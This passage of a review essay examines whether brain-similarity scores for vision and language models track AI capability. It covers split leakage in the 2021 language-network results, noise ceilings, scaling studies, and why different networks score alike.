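*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, extended the work to more models. Idan Blank, the second author of the 2021 paper, co-wrote both critiques.

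Schrimpf and colleagues picked their test sentences at random, which is called a shuffled split. Most passages in Pereira2018 have four sentences, so when a random fifth of all sentences is held out, there is about a 99% chance that the regression was fitted on at least one other sentence from the same passage as a given test sentence. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. A regression can therefore score well by identifying which passage a sentence comes from and predicting a response similar to its neighbours'. A contiguous split prevents this by holding out whole passages.

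To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It represents each sentence with numbers that are similar for neighbouring sentences in the same passage and unrelated across passages, so it encodes only which passage a sentence belongs to and where it falls in that passage. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain responses as well as GPT2-xl or better on all three datasets. In the 2024 analysis of the stories, it explained 103.6 times as much variance.

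Two models can be equally accurate and still predict different parts of a recording, so the researchers also measured the overlap:

overlap = 1 − (V(both) − V(simple)) / V(GPT2-xl)

V is the share of variance that a model predicts on the test data. Suppose GPT2-xl predicts 4%, the simple model 3.5%, and the two together 4.3%. GPT2-xl then adds 0.8 points to the simple model, which is a fifth of its 4%, so the overlap is 80%. With shuffled splits, the timetable accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-xl predicted on the passages, more than 50% on the ECoG sentences and nearly all of it on the stories. Some of this shared variance may still come from language, since sentences in the same passage have related meanings. We can't separate that effect from closeness in time with these datasets.

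The leak also changed which parts of a model looked most like the brain. On the passages, GPT2-xl's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across the model's 48 layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations for the words in a sentence. Subtracting a fixed amount from every published score would therefore not correct the comparisons.

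### What sentence length and position can predict

With contiguous splits, the timetable's score falls to zero by design, because it has no information about a passage it hasn't seen. GPT2-xl's score falls too but stays above zero. Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining score came from simple properties of the text. They used the number of words in each sentence, the sentence's position in its passage, and fixed word embeddings, which carry no information about how words combine. These are the shares of variance that each set of features predicted in the two experiments that make up Pereira2018:

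| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Length, position and fixed word embeddings | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT2-xl alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Best combination that includes GPT2-xl | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Together, length, position and word embeddings did slightly worse than GPT2-xl in the first experiment and better in the second. GPT2-xl explained an average of about 3.4% of the variance across the two experiments, a third of the 10% implied by Schrimpf and colleagues' ceiling. This comparison is rough because the two teams averaged over voxels differently, and the newer measure penalises predictions of the wrong size, which a correlation ignores. The ceiling would also need recalculating with contiguous splits. Even so, GPT2-xl explained far less than 100% of the explainable variance.

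The larger 2026 analysis had similar results. Position, word rate (the number of words in each stretch of text) and fixed word embeddings accounted for more than 85% of what GPT2-xl predicted on the passages. Position and word rate accounted for more than 80% on the ECoG sentences and nearly 100% on the stories, where GPT2-xl predicted almost nothing. Adding GPT2-xl to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. The findings were much the same for three other language models.

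Two simple features, position and word rate, explain the success of untrained models. They accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-xl predicted on each dataset, and adding the network to them didn't significantly improve predictions on any dataset. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a random network comes to carry this information. One of its standard operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly above zero, so when researchers add up the outputs for all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. The network also attaches a fixed set of numbers to each position in the text, and these indicate where a sentence comes in its passage even when the numbers are random.

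The link with next-word prediction depended on which models the researchers included. Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of the original 43 models, using the same next-word scores as in 2021. With contiguous splits, the correlation was significant only when they included the two fixed word embeddings, which predict both words and brain responses poorly. Among the 34 models that use context, better next-word prediction didn't reliably go with a better brain score. The agreement between datasets also mostly disappeared. Without the word embeddings, it was significant in one of nine comparisons.

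### How far the criticism reaches

In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025), a neuroscientist whose own experiments mostly use long stories, replied to a preprint of this work. Nastase agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 paper. But the three datasets are small and unusual, and Nastase warned against treating a failure to reproduce a result on them as evidence that the result is false in general. Larger studies, including one that scanned about 100 people, had also found that better next-word predictors fit brain data better.

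Nastase also questioned the choice of voxels. The test that locates the language network picks out voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general. A regression has to predict how a voxel's response varies between sentences, and a voxel that responds strongly to every sentence has little variation to predict. Hadidi and colleagues reply in the published paper that these regions do vary reliably between sentences, but they accept that simple features may have an unusual advantage there.

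The published version is more careful than the preprint. The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, blamed "many impactful yet unreliable findings" on questionable methods, especially shuffled splits. The 2026 paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets. It reviews 28 studies that used other data and finds shuffled splits in only one. It also points out that noisy data and small samples put large models at a disadvantage against simple ones, because a regression with thousands of features is more likely to fit noise.

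Controlling for word position can also remove signal related to comprehension. In the ECoG experiment, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the original researchers took this as a sign of the reader building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that tracks word position will predict that rise, but so would a good model of comprehension.

Other work suggests that language models do carry information about brain responses. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that transformers predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* finds that the correlations between models and brain responses remained when the number of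 model features was sharply reduced, and that they appeared only for models trained on human language. Both results support the claim that something a model learns from text helps to predict brain responses, but not the much stronger claim that models explain nearly 100% of the explainable variance.

### Using other brains as the standard

Feather and colleagues want the field to agree on what counts as success, and they propose the NeuroAI Turing Test as the standard. To pass, a model of a whole organism must match the organism's behaviour, and its internal activity must differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's.

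The researchers choose a measure, such as linear predictivity or representational similarity analysis. They use it to measure the distance between the brains of every pair of animals or people, and then between the model and each brain. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of distances and the model-to-brain distances aren't systematically larger than the brain-to-brain distances.

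For this to be fair, both comparisons need the same correction for noise. When the measure is a regression, the corrected score is:

corrected score = C(p₁, b₂) / √(C(p₁, p₂) × C(b₁, b₂))

C is a correlation across stimuli left out of the fit. The experimenters divide the repeated trials into two halves, and b₁ and b₂ are the target animal's average responses in each half. The predictions p₁ and p₂ come from regressions fitted separately to the two halves. The numerator is the ordinary score, and the denominator corrects it for noise in the target's responses and noise that the regression picked up during fitting. Both terms in the denominator get the Spearman-Brown correction, since each uses only half of the trials. The formula is the same whether the predictor is a network or another animal.

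Suppose a network gets a corrected score of 0.54 for a monkey's IT cortex, and another monkey's IT gets 0.60. The network has captured about half of the available correlation if the standard is a perfect score of 1, but 90% if the standard is the second monkey's score. The difference between 0.60 and 1 comes from responses that the first monkey produces reliably but that can't be predicted from the second monkey's recordings. Feather and colleagues argue that papers should report both comparisons, because brain-to-brain scores often end up in the supplementary material, which makes models look further from the brain-to-brain standard than they are.

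By this standard, the best vision models are at about 90% on common IT datasets, while Feather and colleagues list language among the areas where models still fall short. One source they cite for this is the same 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues that reported nearly 100%. Whether a model has explained all of the explainable variance can evidently depend on the standard used.

The brain-to-brain standard is also flawed, because the regression can use thousands of units from a network but may have only a hundred or so neurons from the other monkey. That monkey then scores badly partly because most of its neurons are missing from the comparison. Feather and colleagues recommend pooling neurons from several animals to reduce this problem, but many monkey studies have only two animals.

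Small samples also weaken the statistical test. If each comparison gives a single number, two monkeys produce two brain-to-brain scores (each one predicting the other) and two model-to-brain scores. Even if both model scores are lower than both monkey scores, that would happen by chance one time in six. A model fails a standard rank-based test only if that probability is below one in twenty, so with two monkeys it could never fail. The verdict would depend entirely on the second condition, that the model's distances aren't systematically larger.

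### Why a ceiling marks the end of a dataset

A model at the ceiling has predicted everything that this set of recordings can be used to check. A second model at the ceiling would get the same score even if it worked quite differently, and telling the two apart would require a better measurement.

Feather and colleagues write that a pass may mean current datasets are too simple to rule out the best existing models, and they recommend further rounds with new stimuli and new measures. For example, they consider the monkey recordings that Brain-Score first used for V4 and IT more or less exhausted, and they advise researchers to move to other datasets. They do not suggest that anyone has finished modelling IT.

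New data can also raise the ceiling. In mouse visual cortex, brain-to-brain scores rise when researchers show more stimuli, so a model that matched the old ceiling may fall short of the new one. A model can exceed a brain-to-brain score without being a better copy of any one brain. If it captures what most brains have in common, it may predict each brain better than another brain does, because the other brain has its own quirks.

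The 2021 results show how much the score depends on the stimuli. Taken at face value, GPT2-xl's scores were nearly 100% of the ceiling when people read sentences and short passages and 32% when they listened to stories, with the same model and brain network in both cases. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that stories may require the listener to keep track of a longer context, which the models handled poorly. If they had tested only the sentences and passages, they would not have seen this shortfall.

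None of the three experiments asked participants to say or write anything, although the language network is also active when people produce language. Even a valid score of 100% on all three would not show how well a model matches the network's activity during language production.

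## Do more capable models fit the brain better?

If similarity scores measure progress towards general AI, the language models that came after GPT2-xl should score clearly higher than it did. Newer image networks should also score clearly higher than older ones, because image networks have improved greatly since researchers began scoring them.

Researchers have used three proxies for capability: parameter count, amount of training, and benchmark results. These usually rise together, so a correlation between brain-similarity score and model size may come from the extra training data that larger models tend to get. The most useful studies change one proxy at a time.

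### The early rise in vision

Most vision research measures capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that networks sort into 1,000 categories. At first, accuracy on ImageNet and fit to monkey IT rose together. Among the networks that Schrimpf and colleagues compared in 2018, the correlation was 0.92, although it was already weaker for the most accurate ones.

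Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, checked whether more accurate networks still fit the brain better. Among 104 networks on the Brain-Score website, the more accurate ones tended to fit three sets of IT recordings worse. The researchers then scored 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys that had each seen only 14 images. The monkeys fixated on many different points in each image, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture drove each neuron. Fit again got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the neurons about as well as a much larger network with 84.9%.

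The maps suggested a reason. The neurons responded most to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near a face, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best matched them often responded strongly to the background.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to several hundred networks, 111 of which recognised objects as accurately as people. On the Brain-Score recordings, fit to IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variance, and then declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at labelling ImageNet photographs, fitted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

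It is less certain that scores fall at high accuracy than that they stop rising. The trend lines on the Brain-Score data follow the best score at each level of accuracy, and the network at the peak, VOneGRCNN, has a first stage modelled on the visual area V1. Engineers who care only about accuracy have little reason to build such networks, so the best scores may fall partly because few people have tried to make a highly accurate network that resembles the brain. But Linsley, Feng and Serre also found that scores rise and then fall in a library of standard computer-vision networks, where this explanation is less convincing.

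They also checked which features of the networks went with a better fit. Below the turning point, higher accuracy and more training data both went with a better fit. Above it, nothing they checked made a significant difference, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the type of network. For forecasting, it hardly matters whether the score falls or stays flat after the turning point, because either way it doesn't rise as networks improve.

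### Six hundred networks under controlled conditions

Published networks differ from one another in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves, with different numbers of parameters and training images. They scored each one against monkey recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also measured its fit to behaviour, meaning how closely its pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates. These formulas describe how the two scores rose with training compute:

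fit to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

fit to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

C is the training compute in units of 1e13 operations, and both scores are shares of the highest possible score. As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so fit to neurons approaches 0.48 and fit to behaviour approaches 1. These are the values that the formulas give:

| Training compute, in operations | Fit to neurons | Fit to behaviour |
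|---|---|---|
| 1e17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1e19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1e21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1e23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When operations increase ten-thousandfold, from 1e19 to 1e23, fit to neurons rises by only 0.05, while fit to behaviour rises by 0.26. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same pattern in networks that learned from unlabelled images. They warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested, so the bottom rows are rough guides.

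Fit to behaviour compares the answers that networks and primates give, and uses no brain recordings. It closely followed accuracy on ImageNet, which makes it look like the better gauge of progress, but a forecaster who relied on it would in effect be doing ordinary capability testing.

The plateau also depends on the region. Fit improved most with scale in IT, less in V4 and V2, and least in V1, where even small networks with little training did fairly well. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. For the best fit at a given amount of compute C, Gokce and Schrimpf recommend increasing the number of images in proportion to C^0.7 and the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.3.

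### Is there still a link among accurate networks?

A follow-up paper, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), scored the same collection of networks on eight datasets. These included electrode recordings from monkeys, human fMRI, and electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measure the brain's electrical signals and magnetic fields, respectively, from outside the head. The paper also added 12 larger public networks, some trained on more than two billion images. Scores levelled off on every dataset, and the larger networks followed the curves fitted to the smaller ones.

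Even so, the score still followed accuracy to some extent. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, Gokce and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and average score of 0.67 for 142 networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for 124 trained on EcoSet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. This seems to contradict the decline that Linsley, Feng and Serre reported.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. A range that starts at 40% accuracy includes many networks below the 70% turning point, where everyone agrees that fit rises with accuracy. Accuracy also varies for different reasons in the two studies. Gokce and colleagues trained many of their networks on only part of the images, and a network trained on too little data will both name objects badly and fit the brain poorly. Linsley, Feng and Serre compared networks that engineers had improved over a decade by many different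 methods. The average trend in fit can also keep rising as accuracy increases, even while the best scores fall.

The remaining gains are small. In the 2026 study, a small vision transformer scored 0.529 on average, and a much larger version scored 0.539.

The amount of brain data had a much larger effect. When Gokce and colleagues used more images to fit the regression from network to brain, each doubling of the number of images raised scores by roughly the same amount. On four of the eight datasets, their fitted curves approach a perfect score of 1 as the number of images grows. The same network can therefore score higher in a later year because neuroscientists have recorded more data. Comparing a 2018 score with a 2026 score to measure AI progress requires checking that both used the same recordings and number of images.

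### Size, training and images in one family

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) separated three influences on the score by using eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images. They used fMRI data from eight people and MEG data from four, all looking at photographs.

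Training roughly tripled the correlation between the network's predictions and the fMRI signal, from 0.03 to 0.09. These are raw correlations averaged over many voxels, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The score reached half of its final value after about 2% of the training.

Size made much less difference. The average score was 0.096 for a version with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, an 11% increase for about 50 times as many parameters. The comparison left out the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters. Its reported average after training, 0.09, is no higher than the smallest version's, although the two averages may not cover the same voxels.

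The average hides differences between regions. Fit to V1 and V2 developed early in training and hardly depended on network size. Fit to parts of the prefrontal cortex developed much later and improved more with extra parameters. These frontal areas may be an exception to the plateau, and a score based on them might track capability for longer than one based on visual areas. However, the signal in these frontal areas is weak, and the participants were only looking at photographs.

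The type of image mattered too. Raugel and colleagues trained three versions on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells. All three fit the brain better than an untrained network, but the version trained on ordinary photographs fit best. A network can therefore gain a useful ability, such as expertise in reading microscope slides, that adds comparatively little to its score.

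### Language models outgrow the language network

In one of the first studies of language model size, *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that larger models predicted fMRI recordings better. But larger models usually represent each word with more numbers, which gives the regression that predicts the recordings more variables to fit. This alone could explain the improvement.

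AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, removed that advantage by using 128 units from every model. They chose the units with the same test that neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain. With the number of units fixed, a model's size no longer reliably predicted its score.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran their main experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. They tested eight of the models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points over about 300 billion training tokens (words or parts of words). They used five sets of brain recordings and held out whole topics or stories from the regression, which avoids the leak that inflated the 2021 scores.

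The study compared the brain scores with two kinds of ability. Two collections of grammar tests measured formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules, such as which verb form goes with a plural subject. Six benchmarks measured functional competence, which is the ability to use language to reason and to apply knowledge of the world. They cover school science questions, social situations and physical common sense.

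For the first 128 million tokens, the brain scores stayed close to those of an untrained model. They then rose sharply, peaked between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or fell slightly until the end of training. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion tokens. Functional competence appeared later and was still improving long after the brain scores had stopped rising. Across training, the brain scores followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence.

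The link between brain scores and next-word prediction, which the 2021 study had emphasised, was strong only for about the first 2 billion tokens. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly were also the ones that people read slowly. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. In the larger models, brain scores and the match with reading times eventually moved in opposite directions.

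*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the connection with grammar. In most people, the language network is mainly in the left hemisphere. The paper reports that language models began to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right at around 10 billion tokens of training. This happened as the models learned to tell well-formed sentences from badly formed ones, and it didn't follow their progress in arithmetic. The experiment used two Pythia models and one OLMo-2 model.

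These token counts can be converted into Cannell's units. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so when the largest Pythia model reached 8 billion tokens it had used:

6 × 6.9 billion × 8 billion = 3.3e20 operations

Cannell's figure for the human linguistic cortex is 1e24, about 3,000 times as much. GPT-3 used about 900 times as much. The brain score therefore stopped rising long before Cannell would expect a model to match the region's abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models could still improve on the brain datasets, so the score didn't stop rising because it had reached its ceiling.

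The Pythia models are small by current standards, so these results can't rule out a second rise in much stronger models. They do show that a model can gain a good deal of knowledge and reasoning ability without fitting the language network any better.

### Evidence that fit keeps rising with performance

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came to a much more favourable conclusion from 630 models. The brain data were fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. For 594 vision models, the correlation between brain score and ImageNet accuracy was 0.53. For 36 language models with up to 72 billion parameters, the correlation between brain score and a combined score on six difficult benchmarks was 0.89. The brain score therefore accounts for 28% of the variation in performance among the vision models and 79% among the language models.

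The language result is the best evidence that the score still rises with capability in fairly strong models. It held for each of the six benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions (both 0.76). There is also little sign of a plateau. A curve that flattens out fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 80% of the variance instead of 78%.

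But Shen and colleagues used brain recordings of people looking at photographs, not reading or listening, and gave the language models written captions for the same photographs. A high score therefore means that a model represents two captions similarly when the brain responds similarly to the two photographs. A stronger language model may well score higher because it captures more of what a caption describes, but this is little evidence about the brain's language network.

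Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is also open to question. It is closely related to representational similarity analysis. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried CKA on recordings of brain responses to language, models scored about the same with random strings of tokens as with the real text, and untrained models scored higher than trained ones. That is a serious failure, but it may not apply to recordings of people looking at pictures. In vision, Gokce and colleagues found that CKA showed the same overall trends as regression, though less clearly.

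The 36 language models also come from a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Models in a family share much of their design and training, so these provide less evidence than 36 unrelated models would. Larger models in these families also tend to do better on benchmarks, and the correlation alone doesn't separate the effect of ability from the effect of size.

Shen and colleagues also followed models through training and found that the brain score rose before performance did. In the Pythia models, the brain score began to rise after about 1% of training and was stable by about 10%. By then, the models had reached only about half of their final scores on two language benchmarks. A family of vision models had 85% of its final brain score after 20% of training. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may need to become brain-like before they can reach high performance.

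Brain scores rise before scores on grammar tests, but this order doesn't show that the step is necessary. Benchmarks usually mark each answer as right or wrong, so a model can improve for some time before its marks change, while a correlation with brain activity reflects gradual improvement from the start. AlKhamissi and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the order.

The two teams largely agree on the timing. Both find that the brain scores of Pythia models rise early and then level off while performance keeps improving. An early rise may be a useful sign that training is going well. But the scores had leveled off when roughly half of the measured improvement was still to come, so they couldn't have been used to estimate how much remained.

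### Changing the fit on purpose

Correlations do not show whether fitting the brain helps a model perform well. Several teams have tested this by changing how well a model fits the brain and then measuring its abilities.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models retrained to fit brain recordings poorly while keeping their general ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that had kept their fit. Training models to fit the recordings better often improved their linguistic performance. This is good evidence that some of what the score measures is useful for language. It also agrees with the finding that brain scores follow formal competence, since the tests measured linguistic skill rather than general reasoning.

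In vision, the same kind of experiment gave the opposite result. When Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on brain recordings alongside its usual task, its average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The four other networks they tried also fit the brain better but became less accurate.

Linsley and colleagues improved fit without reducing accuracy. They trained six networks on ImageNet while also rewarding them for relying on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT better than any others in the study.

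So networks can gain accuracy while losing fit, gain fit while losing accuracy, or gain fit without losing accuracy, depending on how engineers train them. The relation between score and capability depends partly on the training methods in use at the time. A correlation found in the networks of 2018 was not a reliable guide to those of 2023, and one found in today's models may not last either.

### What the newest models add

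Outside researchers can compute these scores only for models whose internal activations they can read. This rules out most of the leading commercial models, so the evidence comes mainly from smaller, open ones.

The most recent comparison of large multimodal models is by Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They tested seven models that process video, sound and text together, one of them with about 100 billion parameters. They compared the models with fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*, with the cortex divided into 1,000 patches. The models' scores were stable across participants, which suggests that the differences between models are real.

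Seven models are still too few to establish a link with capability. With seven data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even if the correlation were 0.8, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.12 (almost no relation) to 0.97 (an almost perfect one).

Zhang and colleagues also used the brain as a guide for improving models. They added seven small modules to each of three models, one for each of seven large networks in the cortex, and trained each module on questions meant to draw on that network's abilities. Accuracy improved in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In 14 of them, the gain was larger than with modules of the same size without this training, and the average advantage was 3.3 percentage points. The result suggests that the brain's organisation can give engineers useful ideas, but it doesn't show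 that a model's similarity score measures how capable it is.

Gokce and colleagues included a few newer kinds of model in their vision study. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, scored highest in this small group on the fMRI and MEG datasets. An older design, trained to resist doctored images, did best on the monkey recordings and EEG. The two models' overall averages were fairly close, even though only Qwen3-VL can answer questions about a picture in words.

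AlKhamissi told Foom in *language models resemble more than just language cortex* that newer language models are "probably" still becoming more similar to the brain, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it." His results cover only the brain's language network. He and his colleagues suggest that the knowledge and reasoning models acquire later in training might match other parts of the brain.

### Where the score moves and where it goes flat

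The studies use different measures of capability, but most of them place the rise at the low end of the range they tested:

| Study | Where the score rises | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Linsley, Feng and Serre | Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet | The best scores fall |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Mostly below about 1e19 operations of training | Fit to neurons creeps towards 0.48 |
| Raugel and colleagues | Half of the final score by 2% of training | Slower gains, latest in prefrontal areas |
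| AlKhamissi and colleagues | From about 0.1 billion to 8 billion tokens | Flat or slightly falling up to 300 billion |
| Shen and colleagues, during training | From 1% to 10% of training, in language models | Roughly stable |
| Shen and colleagues, across language models | Throughout the range tested | No clear plateau |

In vision, the score separates networks that can't recognise everyday objects from networks that usually can. Image networks passed 70% accuracy on ImageNet in the mid-2010s, and most of their improvement since then has barely changed the score. In language, the score separates models that haven't learned grammar from models that have, and a language model learns grammar in the first few per cent of a training run that was small by current standards.

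The abilities that still separate AI systems from skilled people lie well beyond both of these points. Only Shen and colleagues' comparison of 36 language models suggests that the score keeps rising among models that can do some mathematics and science, and it used brain recordings of people looking at photographs. Until someone repeats it with recordings of people reading or reasoning, and with a measure that distinguishes real sentences from random ones, forecasters should expect similar scores on the language network for a model that has only just mastered grammar and a far more capable one.

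## Why do very different models fit about equally well?

Networks built in different ways for different tasks often get nearly the same similarity score for the same brain region. This makes it harder to treat a good score as a sign that a network has rebuilt the region, because either all of these different networks have rebuilt it or something else produces the score.

### From nine networks to 224

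*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks that had learned to label ImageNet photographs. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 20.9% of test images, compared with 4.9% for the most accurate network. The brain data came from fMRI scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places.

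The researchers used representational similarity analysis to measure the effects of training and fitting separately. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than the same networks with random weights. Fitting, which let some features count more than others, improved the match by a further 124%. The researchers checked this on pictures and people left out of the fit.

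Fitting helps so much because a network can have the right features in the wrong proportions, such as too many units for vertical edges, and reweighting corrects that.

After training and fitting, all nine networks, including AlexNet, matched IT equally well. They also matched V1 equally well, with more weight on their early layers. Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared design, many layers of filters that each process a small patch of the image, matters more than their differences.

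All nine models had learned the same task from nearly the same photographs, which might explain the tie. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared a more varied set of 224 models, and very different designs still scored alike. The variety of images a model was trained on affected its score most consistently.

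Networks also share shortcomings. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) tested 14 networks and found that none fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects. The results were similar whatever the network's design or training.

### Forty-seven models and a thousand short videos

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It scored 47 image and video models on 19 visual regions, using fMRI data from ten people who watched three-second videos. The researchers used 1,000 clips that each person saw three times to fit their regressions and choose the best layer for each region. They then tested the regressions on 102 clips that each person saw ten times.

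These are the scores of four of the models under linear predictivity, as a share of the brain-to-brain score. The last column gives the scores for a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces.

| Model | What it learned to do | V1 | V4 | Face region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large version | Fill in hidden parts of videos | 110% | 92% | 74% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | Match pictures with captions | 80% | 89% | 102% |
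| VGGT | Work out the 3D layout of a scene | 95% | 84% | 101% |
| ResNet-50 | Name the object in a photograph | 78% | 71% | 85% |

A model that reads depth and one that matches captions come out almost level in the face region, though neither trained specifically on faces.

Höfling and colleagues counted a model as "effectively equivalent" to the top one if its average score fell within a range around the top model's average. To calculate that range, they drew ten people at random from their ten participants, allowing repeats, and averaged the top model's scores for that group. They repeated the draw many times and took the range that contained 95% of the averages. If the top model averaged 0.24 with a range of 0.21 to 0.27, for example, a model that averaged 0.22 would tie with it.

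By this rule, most regions had several equivalent models. But the rule is lenient, because some people's recordings are much easier to predict than others', which widens the range. A model could score below the top one in all ten people and still count as equivalent. Comparing models person by person would probably find fewer equivalents.

Höfling and colleagues also describe linear predictivity as saturated in almost all regions. The best model matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain score in 13 of the 19 regions and reached between 79% and 97% of it in the other six. Noise in the recordings keeps the brain-to-brain score low. Predicting each person's recordings from the average of the other nine people's gives a substantially higher target, which the researchers think may be more meaningful. In absolute terms, the best models predicted only about 24% of the variance in V4.

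Under representational similarity analysis, the largest V-JEPA 2 model fell further short of the brain-to-brain score, reaching between 30% and 86% of it depending on the region.

Not every model tied. Twenty-six of the 47 were ResNet-50 networks trained on the same 4 million indoor scenes, each for a different task, and they scored consistently worse than the rest. One of them was trained to classify objects, much like the ResNet-50 in the table, but it predicted only 11% of the variance in V4, compared with 19% for the network in the table. The most likely reason is the narrow range of training images, which fits the result from Conwell and colleagues. The measure can therefore distinguish poorly trained networks from well trained ones, but it doesn't reliably distinguish well trained networks from each other.

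### Comparing a region's relations with its neighbours

Höfling and colleagues then tried a stricter test, which relies on a brain region resembling some regions more than others. One person's V1 activity predicts another person's V1 well and V2 nearly as well, but it predicts regions that respond to whole objects less well. A region's alignment pattern is its list of scores against all 19 regions. A network layer that really resembles V1 should have V1's pattern too.

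Here is a small example with invented scores for four regions:

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.67 |

Both models score 0.6 for V1, so they tie on an ordinary benchmark. Model A's scores drop outside V1 much as the brain's do. Model B predicts the face region better than it predicts V1, so whatever it has in common with V1 is probably common to much of the visual cortex.

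The patterns are similar from person to person. Under representational similarity analysis, the correlation between individual patterns and the average pattern of the other participants ranged from 0.68 in V4 to 0.91 in V1. As an independent check, the researchers compared the patterns with the density of nerve fibres between regions, using scans of 1,065 other people. The two agreed closely in V1 and V2 and better than chance in six of the 19 regions, but the fibre maps give the patterns little support elsewhere.

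Every model matched the brains less closely than the brains matched each other. Models that had tied on the ordinary score now differed sharply, and those with the best scores often matched the patterns poorly. V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores under both measures but matched the patterns of most regions badly. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to tie for first place on both the score and the pattern, most regions had few candidates left, and V-JEPA 2 was eliminated in most regions.

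### How close untrained networks come

An untrained network can't recognise anything, so its score measures how much of a match comes from the network's structure alone. That amount varies by brain region, and researchers have argued for years about how large it is in V1.

Truzzi and Cusack found in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (2020) that a network's architecture contributed more to its match with brain activity than its learned weights did. The independent researcher Nils Leutenegger reported in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) that a small untrained network matched human V1 better than a trained copy did, even though the trained copy named 75% of its test images correctly and the untrained one only 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Leutenegger also reported in *Supervised Training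 Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) that one pass through the training data cut the match with V1 by 25% to 90%.

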